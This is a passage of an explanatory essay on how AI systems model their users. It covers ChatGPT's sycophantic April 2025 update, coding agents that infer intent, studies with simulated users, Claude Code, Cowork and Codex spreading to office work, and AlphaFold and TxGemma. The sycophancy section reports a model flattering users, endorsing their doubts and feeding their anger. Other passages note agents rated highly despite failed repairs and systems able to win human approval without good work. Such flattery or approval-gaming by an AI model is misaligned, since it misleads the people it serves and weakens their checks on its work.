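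Checks that do not depend on the user's reaction can catch some of these faults. Cursor runs each new version of Composer through a set of benchmarks before releasing it. Tests that the agent cannot see or edit, security scans, and bug reports from months later would also help.

### When users like the fault

Users would object to the earlier examples if they knew about them, but many liked the flaws ChatGPT had in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made it flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

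OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why an update made ChatGPT more flattering. OpenAI combines several rewards to train ChatGPT, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and in some cases memory seemed to make the flattery worse.

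OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before its release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against good test results, and it relied on the results. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

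The episode partly supports Cursor's argument, because problems that the tests had missed became clear within three days of the release, and user feedback was among the signals OpenAI was watching. But ratings of single answers had rewarded the behaviour that people objected to once they saw more of it. Programmers can at least check code with a compiler and tests, whose results flattery doesn't affect, while someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job has no comparable check. OpenAI promised to let expert judgement block future launches even when the comparisons with users looked good.

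## Coding agents that infer what their user meant

When a programmer delegates a whole task, the agent has to infer more about what they want than a tool that only suggests the next few lines. Suppose a developer types "make the login page faster" and goes to lunch. The agent has to work out whether the page is slow to load or the server is slow to check the password. It also has to decide whether it may add a new software library, and whether to change the password check at all. Programmers deliberately make these checks slow to hinder attackers who try millions of passwords, so the easiest way to speed up logins may be to weaken security.

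### What a wrong guess costs

A developer can dismiss a wrong autocomplete suggestion with a glance and a keystroke, but a wrong guess at the start of an hour-long task can waste the hour. Suppose the agent is 70% sure that the developer means loading time, and a wrong guess wastes 60 minutes. Guessing then wastes 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes on average, while asking takes perhaps one minute. With a good record of what this developer usually means, the agent might be 95% sure, which cuts the expected loss to 3 minutes. Asking would still take less time on average unless the agent were more than about 98% sure.

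If the developer is at the keyboard and knows the answer, a user model saves at most the minute a question would take. It helps much more when the developer is away, when the task involves dozens of such choices, or when the agent would not otherwise notice there was a choice to make.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn took about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. Users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. The objections include reports of ordinary bugs, so they do not measure how often the agent misread a request. The developers were also early adopters, who may be unusually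 demanding.

### Taking the details away

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much missing details matter and how much an agent can recover by asking. The study used 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks in which automatic tests check the repair. GPT-4o rewrote each report as a vague summary. Agents worked with the full report, with only the summary, or with the summary and a simulated user. GPT-4o also played the user and used the full report to answer questions. In the last setting, the researchers told the agents that details were missing and that they had to ask.

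Every model did significantly better when it asked questions, by up to 74%, but still significantly worse than when it had the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Noticing that something was missing was harder. In another test, the agents received a random mix of full and vague reports and could choose whether to ask questions. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the vague reports. When the instructions strongly encouraged them, it asked nothing about 18% of the vague reports and asked needlessly about only 3% of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good at programming, never asked questions under any instructions.

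Unlike most people who complain about a slow login page, the simulated user could say which files needed changing.

Much newer agents still gain a lot from conversation. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents on 72 tasks with a simulated developer who may begin with a vague complaint or suggest the wrong cause. The best agent after one turn, Claude Fable 5.1, had solved 31.9% of the tasks. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had solved 81.9%. Vague requests explain only part of the difference, because 22 of the tasks contain two linked problems. The simulated developer also chooses what to say next partly from test results, whereas a real developer would have to notice any remaining problem, such as a login page that was still slow.

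### A second agent that studies the user

*ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs a coding agent with a partner whose only job is to model the user. "ToM" stands for *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The system would handle the login request roughly as follows.

1. The coding agent decides whether to consult its partner. If it does, it sends a question, such as what "faster" probably means to this developer, together with the session so far.
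2. The partner starts with a summary of the developer's coding preferences and style of communication. It can also search or read records of earlier sessions, by default in up to three steps.
3. The partner returns suggestions, for example that this developer wants measurements before any change, dislikes new libraries and expects a test. The coding agent adds them to its own input and carries on.
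4. After the session, the partner stores the full log, writes an analysis of what the developer wanted and preferred, and revises the overall summary.

The record of the user therefore sits outside the coding agent, in files that a person can inspect or keep on their own computer. Zhou and colleagues argue that this separation also lets the coding agent concentrate on the code. The separation applies only to what the system has learned about one individual, because both agents run on general models that already contain a lot of information about people.

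On the vague reports from *Ambig-SWE*, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, solved 63.4% of tasks with the partner and 51.9% without it. The benchmark has no earlier sessions, so the gain cannot have come from remembering the user. A second look at the current conversation apparently helped by itself.

To test memory, the researchers derived 15 developer profiles from 453 real sessions and gave each profile a history of 20 sessions. GPT-5 played a user who fit the profile and might answer only one question. The agent solved 59.7% of tasks with the partner and 18.1% without it. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.) With every model, letting the coding agent search the old logs by itself worked less well than using the partner, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it lowered the score from 18.7% to 14.4%.

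The 41.6-point gain is hard to interpret. The tests check whether the code works, not whether it suits the developer's taste, so the partner probably helped mainly by getting missing details out of a reluctant simulated user. GPT-5 also rewrote the old sessions to match the profiles before it played users with those same profiles, so the habits the partner had to infer were more consistent than a real person's.

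The simulated users also rated the agent from 1 to 5, and the partner raised the average from 2.57 to 3.62. Cases in which the agent failed the task but still received a high rating rose from 8.8% to 21.5%, although it failed less often overall. The researchers examined 44 of these cases and concluded that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication, not mistaking failure for success. Still, a high rating doesn't establish that a repair works, and in these cases only the tests showed that it had failed.

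Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74.1% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12.1% after editing them. The study had no control group, and some suggestions the developers found useful, such as keeping edits small or adding a test, would suit most programmers. Also giving the same developers generic advice would have shown how much the user model contributed.

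### Practising on simulated users

A model can also learn to deal with users during training, but it needs users to practise with. Real people are slow and expensive, so researchers use language models to simulate them. The training environment then contains a model of human behaviour, and the agent adapts to that model, accurate or not.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from the observation that training usually rewards each answer separately. An immediate edit to the login page may then score better than a question, even if the question would lead to a better result. In their method, the model writes a reply, and a simulated user with a hidden goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply is the average score of the conversations that could follow it:

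score = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

Length is the number of tokens, λ sets the penalty on it, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. On coding problems, the best trained version of a small Llama model passed 14.0% of the tests, compared with 11.0% for the original model when instructed to ask questions and 9.3% without that instruction. In a study of 201 people writing documents rather than code, the method raised satisfaction by 17.6%.

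In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent with simulated users who had different preferences, such as not being asked questions. Cursor's Composer had been able to protect its reward by asking questions, but this agent's reward fell by 0.1 for a question the user could not answer and by 0.5 for one the user would have to investigate. The table gives scores out of 100 for vague requests, where the agent had to find the functions that needed changing.

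| Agent | Finding the right code | Sparing the user effort | Following preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained on task success only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained on all three | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on success alone made the agent better at the task but worse at following preferences. Adding the other two rewards corrected this with almost no loss of performance on vague requests, but on precise ones the agent's rate of complete repairs fell from 55.8% to about 53%. When 33 people with programming experience tried the agents, they gave the fully trained one an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. The fully trained agent solved 71% of the problems, and the untrained one solved 70%.

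More realistic simulated users can also make an assistant better at dealing with people, with little effect on its technical ability. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators and asked 283 people to compare the results. Training against a language model told to act like a user produced no measurable gain, with people preferring the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time. Training against a model that had learned from real users' messages raised this to 58%. The two trained assistants did not differ significantly on the coding and mathematics questions in a separate benchmark.

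### An easy audience

AI agents tend to perform better in tests with simulated users than with real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which were more polite, gave more details at the start and complained less. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that results also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to coding.

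The closest evidence for coding comes from *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026), which built simulated developers from 89 recorded sessions. For each session, the paper lists what the developer wanted, what would satisfy them and what prompted each request. The simulator's next message scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the developer's real message, and 44.9 when it had to write three messages in a row. In about half of the replays with new agents, it asked for work that the developer had never requested. The simulator from *SWE-Together* (2026), which follows a script of the developer's messages, tended to be too passive. In 96% of its replays, it simply accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue at least once.

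The faults of simulated users matter most for systems like ToM-SWE, because a consistent and cooperative character is easier to model than a person. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that there is no substitute for human data, and proposes building simulated users from GitHub histories and recorded sessions with agents.

### What coding products remember

Commercial products began with the simpler method of having users write down their preferences. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes a text file, CLAUDE.md, that the agent reads at the start of each session. A project can have one for shared rules, and each developer can keep another for personal preferences. Cursor has "rules" and GitHub Copilot has "custom instructions" for the same purpose. A developer who never wants an agent to edit the password check can write that down once instead of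 repeating it every session.

Makers then let agents write their own notes. In June 2025 Cursor introduced Memories, which saved facts from conversations. Claude Code can also keep notes across sessions, including on a user's preferences, in text files the user can edit or delete. The memory that GitHub released for Copilot in early 2026 mainly recorded facts about the project, with references to the code that supported them. An agent can check a note about code by reading the code, but to check a note about a developer it has to ask them or watch what they do next.

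### Questions and tests instead of a user model

An agent may not need to know much about its particular user. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, sorted the information missing from problem reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and steps to reproduce the fault. Hiding one to three categories cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. The researchers then trained a small model to ask about the most useful categories, using questions that a typical user could answer. With these questions, the agent reached 88% of the success rate it had with full reports. GPT-5's questions worked equally well, but it asked an average of 5.1 per task, compared with 3.0 for the small model. The only thing the small model needs to know about people is what someone who reports a bug usually knows. GPT-5 also played the user in this study,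 so real users might answer less helpfully.

Even a fixed template of questions may recover much of what is missing from a report. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Haiku 3.5 used a rigid three-question template for every task, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 explored the code first and adapted its questions. The two models recovered similar shares of the performance they achieved with full reports. They differ in other ways, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of questioning style.

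For the login page, a form could ask what is slow, how the developer will measure the improvement and what must not change. The developer could turn the answers into tests, for example that the page loads within one second on a particular phone and that the password check's settings stay the same. If the agent cannot edit these tests, they also provide an independent audit of its work. To reduce the effort of writing tests, some tools propose them for the user to approve before the agent starts coding.

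No study yet seems to have directly compared such a form with an inferred user model, using the same agent and real developers. The form's clear weakness is that it records only what the developer thinks of. Someone who does not realise that speeding up logins can weaken password security will not write a test for it. A record of that person's past sessions might not mention it either, so the agent would have to know why password checks are slow.

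## Coding agents that became office assistants: Claude Code and Codex

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and writes new files, and it can do this as easily in a folder of receipts as in a folder of code. Physicians wanted MYCIN to explain its medical advice, and chess players wanted engines that were easier to play with and learn from. Users of coding agents went further and gave them work unrelated to programming. Claude Code and Codex are therefore the clearest case of demand for a technical system to do a wider range of work.

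### Users moved first

Anthropic released Claude Code for programmers in 2025. It ran in the terminal, a text-only window for typing commands, which many office workers never open. In *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), Anthropic says it was surprised by how many people without technical jobs tried it anyway. They built agents that organized folders, removed duplicate files and wrote spreadsheet formulas. *Cowork: Claude Code for Everyone Else?*, from the newsletter aicentral, mentions people who used it to control kitchen appliances.

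On January 12, 2026, Anthropic launched Cowork, which offers much the same agent in an ordinary chat window. Once the user gives it access to a folder, it can sort and rename the files, turn screenshots of expenses into a spreadsheet, or draft a report from scattered notes. Anthropic said in *Cowork* (2026), without giving figures, that developers had used Claude Code for coding and then "quickly began using it for almost everything else".

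The software developer Simon Willison had expected this change. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026), he wrote that Claude Code was a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. It could do almost anything a computer can do by running code and commands, but only if the user knew how, so he thought it needed a different interface.

Cowork began as a preview for subscribers who paid $100 or $200 a month, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*. Within two weeks, Anthropic opened it to its $20 plan and to business customers.

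### What people do with Cowork

Anthropic later used an automated system to sort 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 11 to 31, 2026, into 20 categories of work. The sessions came from more than 600,000 organizations. The table shows the largest categories.

| Kind of work | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
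| Software development | 8.7% |
| DevOps and infrastructure (running software and servers) | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

Half of the Cowork sessions fall under business operations or content creation. This includes status reports, slide decks and onboarding checklists, which Anthropic calls "the work around the work". Software development and infrastructure together make up about one session in six. These shares cover only Cowork, and programmers mostly write their code in Claude Code, so the study can't establish whether Anthropic's customers use its agents more for office work than for programming.

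About 5% of sessions were personal, a category that includes personal assistance, hobbies and companionship-style conversations. Personal assistance accounted for 3.8% of all sessions, leaving little more than 1% for hobbies and companionship combined. These sessions came from organizations' accounts, yet some involved companionship, which is far from technical work. The sample excludes individual subscribers, who may have more conversations of this kind.

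Anthropic capped the number of sessions it sampled per hour, so busy hours are underrepresented in all of these percentages. Suppose the cap is 1,000 sessions, and coding makes up 5% of the 10,000 sessions in a busy hour and 20% of the 2,000 in a quiet one. The true share of coding over the two hours is 900 out of 12,000, or 7.5%, but the share in the sample would be 12.5%. Because of the cap, the sample also can't show how much people use Cowork in total or how fast that is growing.

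Marketing, finance and human resources have no categories of their own, which Anthropic thinks partly explains why the share for business operations was so large. The company used only three weeks of data because the shares had shifted around May 11, apparently after a change in its labelling system.

### Codex outside software

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which shares only its name with the 2021 code model, also expanded from coding into office work. OpenAI released it in April 2025, at first only for the command line. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), it had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026. OpenAI added a desktop app that February, an update called "Codex for (almost) everything" in April, and plugins for particular office jobs in June.

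The most detailed account of how people use Codex is *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, who found that the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) puts the number of weekly users at more than 5 million. About 20% were *knowledge workers*, meaning people who use Codex for work other than software development, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. Personal users made up a little over 5%.

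The table combines results from Johnston and colleagues with growth figures from OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The percentages cover 28 days, and "active users" are people who used ChatGPT or Codex in that time. Output tokens measure how much text and code the products generated.

| | Individual accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
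| Output tokens that came from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Growth in non-developers using Codex since August 2025 | 137-fold | 189-fold | 12-fold |

The growth figures are the most striking but the least informative, because they start from very small numbers. For example, if 1,000 non-developers and 50,000 developers used Codex in August 2025, and non-developers grew 137-fold while developers grew 10-fold, there would be 137,000 non-developers and 500,000 developers. Developers would account for 450,000 of the 586,000 new users, and non-developers would be just over a fifth of the total. OpenAI suggests that the number of non-developers on its own staff who use Codex grew only 12-fold because so many already used it at the start.

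The method may also have made the starting numbers too small. Johnston and colleagues labelled people as developers or non-developers by their requests in the 30 days before June 11, 2026. If they used the same labels for earlier months, anyone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave up would have no label and be missing from the starting count. This would inflate growth most in the group with the most dropouts, which could well be the non-developers.

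Software was still the main use. Tasks such as writing, understanding and testing code made up a large share of requests in all three populations. In a typical week, 72% of knowledge workers produced documents, images or other files with Codex, but 46% also had it write code and 47% used it for engineering operations. A product manager might build a dashboard instead of asking another team for one. Codex therefore spread partly because office workers began using it for occasional programming. Use also varied by country. IT Brief Australia reports that, according to OpenAI, non-technical tasks made up half of Codex use in Australia.

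Not all of this growth began with users. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments, Codex's share of output tokens was close to zero in January 2026, then rose from about 20% to 75% within a month in the spring. At the time, the company was running training sessions and encouraging every department to adopt Codex. Lawyers at other companies could also use Codex, but those who used either ChatGPT or Codex got, on average, 1.9% of their output tokens from Codex.

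Both companies are describing their own products, and outsiders can't check the underlying logs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, notes that every figure in the Codex study comes from OpenAI. Four of its six authors work there, and the other two, Holtz and Tambe, are academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) says OpenAI released its June report to win back attention from Cowork while both companies were preparing to go public. The analysts still thought Codex's audience was broadening, because they had heard the same from other people.

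### Figures from the autumn

In July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an office agent that uses Codex's technology, and it has since tended to count the two products' users together. *OpenAI launches small business program* (Hall, 2026) gives a combined total of 10 million on July 21. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) puts the total at about 20 million by late August, but also quotes the head of Codex giving that number for Codex alone. At its developer conference on September 29, OpenAI reported more than 35 million weekly users for the two products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

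That is seven times the June figure for Codex, but it includes a product that did not exist in June. It is also only about 3% of the 1.2 billion weekly users that OpenAI claimed in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), most of whom still just chat. The totals don't separate programming from office work, so they can't show whether the share of knowledge workers has risen above 20%.

### A new interface for the same model

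These systems needed very few internal changes to do office work. An agent consists of a general model and an *agent framework*, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. Anthropic says Cowork has the "very same foundations" as Claude Code. Cowork's additions are mostly of three kinds.

- **Interface.** A chat window replaced the terminal, and the user chooses which folders the agent can open.
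- **Connectors.** These link the agent to outside sources of information. A separate browser extension lets it work on websites.
- **Instructions.** Anthropic supplied "skills" that help the agent produce documents and presentations. In February 2026 it also let users write standing instructions about their role and their preferred tone and format.

OpenAI also extended its coding agent to office work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes how the Codex app merged with a new ChatGPT desktop app, where people can switch between Chat, Work and Codex. Plugins connect the agent to email, calendars, Slack and customer databases. In September OpenAI published the agent framework's code, and ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) reports that the same framework runs Codex, ChatGPT Work and a new line of personal agents called dots.

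The standing instructions are a small user model in plain text, which the user can read and delete. Connectors bring in far more information about people, much of it about people other than the user. A marketing manager at the software company Zapier had ChatGPT Work trace the company's contacts with potential customers through its email and customer database to find where employees had failed to follow up. An agent that only edits code seldom sees such information. The user can disconnect the email account but cannot remove the information about people in the general model, which was there before the model was sold to offices and remains when the agent goes back to writing code.

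Office work also changes how people can check the agent. Johnston and colleagues describe software as comparatively easy to verify, whereas a slide deck succeeds if the audience finds it convincing. OpenAI's June report lists forms of verification by field, and those for law and consulting include review by a partner and acceptance by the client. In such work a person's approval is often the only test available, and Kumar and Garrabrant thought a system with a good model of humans could learn to pass that kind of test without doing good work.

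People may not have time for a careful review either. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

By the autumn both companies had largely removed the boundary between chatting and delegating work. Huxiu observed in August that they came from opposite directions, with Anthropic extending Claude Code outwards and OpenAI moving Codex into ChatGPT. Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat product on September 16 (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic brings Cowork directly inside Claude's chat interface*) and did the same for large companies in October. Now every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude moves to a cloud computer if the task needs code or files. In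 *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), Anthropic quotes a manager at the data company Quantium, whose clients kept asking "which Claude should I use". Anthropic selected this testimonial, but the complaint is believable. Customers choosing between several narrow products may prefer a single broad one even if they never asked for any particular new ability.

### Making a specialist from a general model

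Some companies have done the reverse and turned general models into coding specialists. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor made the second version of its coding agent. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it chose using criteria that included the candidates' knowledge of code, their ability to predict Cursor's own code and their running costs.

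Cursor then trained Kimi K2.5 further on text that was mostly code, and after that used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The agent scored 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of real programming problems in several languages, which the team considered comparable to the best systems then available. It cost less to run than those systems, which the team attributes to the agent's exclusive focus on coding. So there is also a commercial case for narrow products, at least for customers who write a lot of code and pay by the token.

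Composer 2 specializes in coding, but it still has to deal with people. Besides rewarding correct code, the team added rewards for communication and coding style. It also penalized effort, using a formula that reflects how users experience delay:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here *x* combines the agent's thinking, its tool calls and the length of its messages, while *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = ½, for example, the penalty is 2(√(1 + *x*) − 1). The first three units of effort then add 2 points to the penalty, but three more units after the first 99 add only 0.3. The team reasons that people notice every extra step in an easy task but hardly notice one more in a task that takes hundreds. The designers wrote this crude model of human patience themselves instead of having the network learn it.

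Cursor also tests whether the agent can work out what people mean. Its own benchmark uses tasks from its engineers' sessions. The task descriptions have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, yet the tasks require changing a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10. A separate set of tests covers ambiguous requests. A specialized model that had lost Kimi K2.5's ability to interpret people would do badly on these tests, so Cursor has no commercial reason to remove that ability.

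OpenAI seems to have stopped making separate coding models for Codex and merged them into its main line. In February 2026, Codex got GPT-5.3-Codex, a model specialized for programming. Its later upgrades, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, were general models. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July for ChatGPT, Codex and outside developers. It is unclear from these releases whether OpenAI combined the training or found that its general model had become good enough at code.

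### Whether a narrow system widened

Claude Code and Codex were narrow in their marketing, interfaces and intended customers, but the models they ran on were always general-purpose. Claude could already draft a memo on request before Cowork existed. The products widened, but it is misleading to describe them as technical systems that learned to model humans under commercial pressure.

The case is therefore weaker evidence against building AI with little information about people than it might seem from the number of users. If Claude Code had run on a model trained only on code, the first users who asked it for a polished report would have got a poor one. Anthropic would then have had to decide whether to pay for a different model, and nobody knows whether it would have. In fact, the company could meet the demand mainly by building a friendlier interface.

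But a truly narrow agent is harder to sell when a rival with a general model can add office work at little extra cost. Customers can then learn and pay for one product instead of two. Shah's argument that people will choose the more useful system applies here even if both agents program equally well.

Using the same model for office work and coding may also affect programmers who never use the office features. OpenAI advertises GPT-5.6 as better at producing documents that follow a customer's templates, and the same model is now available in Codex. As office customers become more valuable, AI companies will have more reason to train their models on what readers of reports and presentations approve of. If they do, that training will also apply to the model programmers use for coding.

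Composer 2 avoids some of this, since Cursor trains it only for coding, but it starts from a model already trained on general text. A better test would be an agent trained on code alone. OpenAI's 2021 code models did not need GPT-3's general training, but they only had to complete short Python functions. A modern agent also has to understand a vague complaint about a slow login page, and code alone may not teach it enough about what people mean.

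## Protein and drug models: AlphaFold and TxGemma

The models behind today's coding agents had learned a great deal about people before they were sold to programmers, whereas AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, learned almost entirely from molecules. Biologists all over the world use AlphaFold even though they can't ask it questions in plain language. TxGemma, a family of drug models that Google released in 2025, includes one version that only predicts and another that also converses. Comparing them offers a rare chance to measure how much predictive accuracy a model loses when it is also trained to converse.

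### From a sequence to a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold's main input is the chain, written as a string of letters. The software also searches databases for related chains from other organisms and lines them up with the original. If two positions tend to change together across these relatives, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one spoils the fit unless the other changes too.

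*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) explains how the second version uses this evidence. The network keeps one table for the related chains and another with an entry for every pair of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. The distances between positions have to be possible in three dimensions. If position A is 5 angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be 20 apart. The network therefore updates the pairs in triangles, using two sides to correct the third. A final component starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates them into a structure. The network refines this structure by running again on its own output.

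AlphaFold gives the user the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. The scores are well calibrated on average. In a test on 10,795 protein chains, a confidence of 90 corresponded to a measured accuracy of about 89 on the same scale, though individual chains varied.

AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that laboratories have determined. Training penalized the distance between the predicted and true positions of the atoms. Jumper and colleagues then had the trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on these and the laboratory structures. In 2020 they entered it in CASP, a blind test on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's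 backbone was 0.96 angstroms, which is less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 angstroms for the next best method.

People did have some influence on this data, since biologists choose which proteins to study. But training doesn't reward predictions for pleasing or persuading anyone, and experiments can show when a prediction is wrong. AlphaFold therefore has almost no need to model people, and CASP was very nearly the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted.

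### Forms and files instead of conversation

Most scientists don't need to run AlphaFold, because they can look up a finished prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, July 2021) presented predicted structures for nearly all human proteins. Decades of laboratory work had covered only 17% of the amino acids in them. The AlphaFold Database, which DeepMind runs with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), now has over 200 million entries.

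For anything that isn't in the database, users can run the open-source code or fill in a web form called AlphaFold Server. The server uses AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. DeepMind met a demand for breadth in this version by also predicting how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Users paste in sequences, pick other molecules from a list and enter the number of copies, according to EMBL-EBI's user course. *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, a paper by users of the server, mentions a limit of 30 predictions a day and results within a few minutes.

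Users wanted AlphaFold's predictions to be easier to interpret, and the database has changed to help them. EMBL-EBI's *New AlphaFold Database entry pages* describes a redesign for users ranging from students and clinicians to structural biologists. Researchers can also add notes to a structure. In October 2026 the database began linking individual amino acids to publications about them, using a separate language model to scan the literature. None of these changes required retraining AlphaFold.

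AlphaFold was popular, but DeepMind dissolved its team, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026. Moon (2026), in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*, uses her headline to link the decision to Google's focus on Gemini, its general model. Randolph, however, reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that many of the researchers had moved to other work more than a year earlier, and that the database and server are still running. John Moult, a co-founder of CASP, told her that DeepMind had picked a problem on which success would be clear, and had succeeded. A narrow system can evidently lose its developers because it has succeeded, without any customer asking for a more conversational one.

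### One drug model in two versions

Google's earlier drug model, Tx-LLM, could not hold a conversation. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) write that this limited its value to scientists, who need a model that can understand complex queries. They trained two versions of its successor from Gemma-2, a general language model with freely downloadable weights.

Both learned from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection of datasets on drugs, proteins and diseases. Wang and colleagues turned about 7 million of its data points into questions. A typical question gives background on the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most drugs out of the brain, and includes a molecule written as a line of text. The model then chooses whether the molecule (A) does not cross the barrier or (B) crosses it. For other questions, the answer is a number, such as how strongly a drug binds to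 a protein.

TxGemma-Predict was trained only on these questions. It comes in three sizes, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). TxGemma-Chat comes in the two larger sizes. Its training mixture was 30% drug data and 70% general examples of instructions and good responses, the kind used to train Gemma-2 to act as an assistant.

The general examples preserved much of Chat's general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects from law to chemistry, the largest Chat model scored 73.9%, close to the original Gemma-2's 75.4%. Predict fell to 53.6%. Predict could still write a sensible paragraph about the blood-brain barrier if that was the first thing a user asked, but it handled follow-up questions badly. After it had classified one molecule as (B), the researchers asked which properties help a drug to cross the barrier, and it gave a reasonable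 list. When they then asked whether this molecule had those properties, and told it not to answer with a letter, it answered "(B)".

### What conversation cost

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on 66 prediction tasks. Chat's scores were a median of about 11% worse than Predict's at the larger size and 10% worse at the smaller one. In their published scores, the larger Predict model did better than the larger Chat model on 59 tasks, worse on six and the same on one. The smaller Predict model beat the larger Chat model, which has three times as many parameters, on about four-fifths of the tasks.

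The table shows six of the tasks. A ranking score is the chance that the model rates a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Measure | Predict, 9 billion | Chat, 9 billion | Predict, 27 billion | Chat, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses the blood-brain barrier | Ranking | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.907 | 0.861 |
| Toxic in clinical trials | Ranking | 0.831 | 0.711 | 0.888 | 0.637 |
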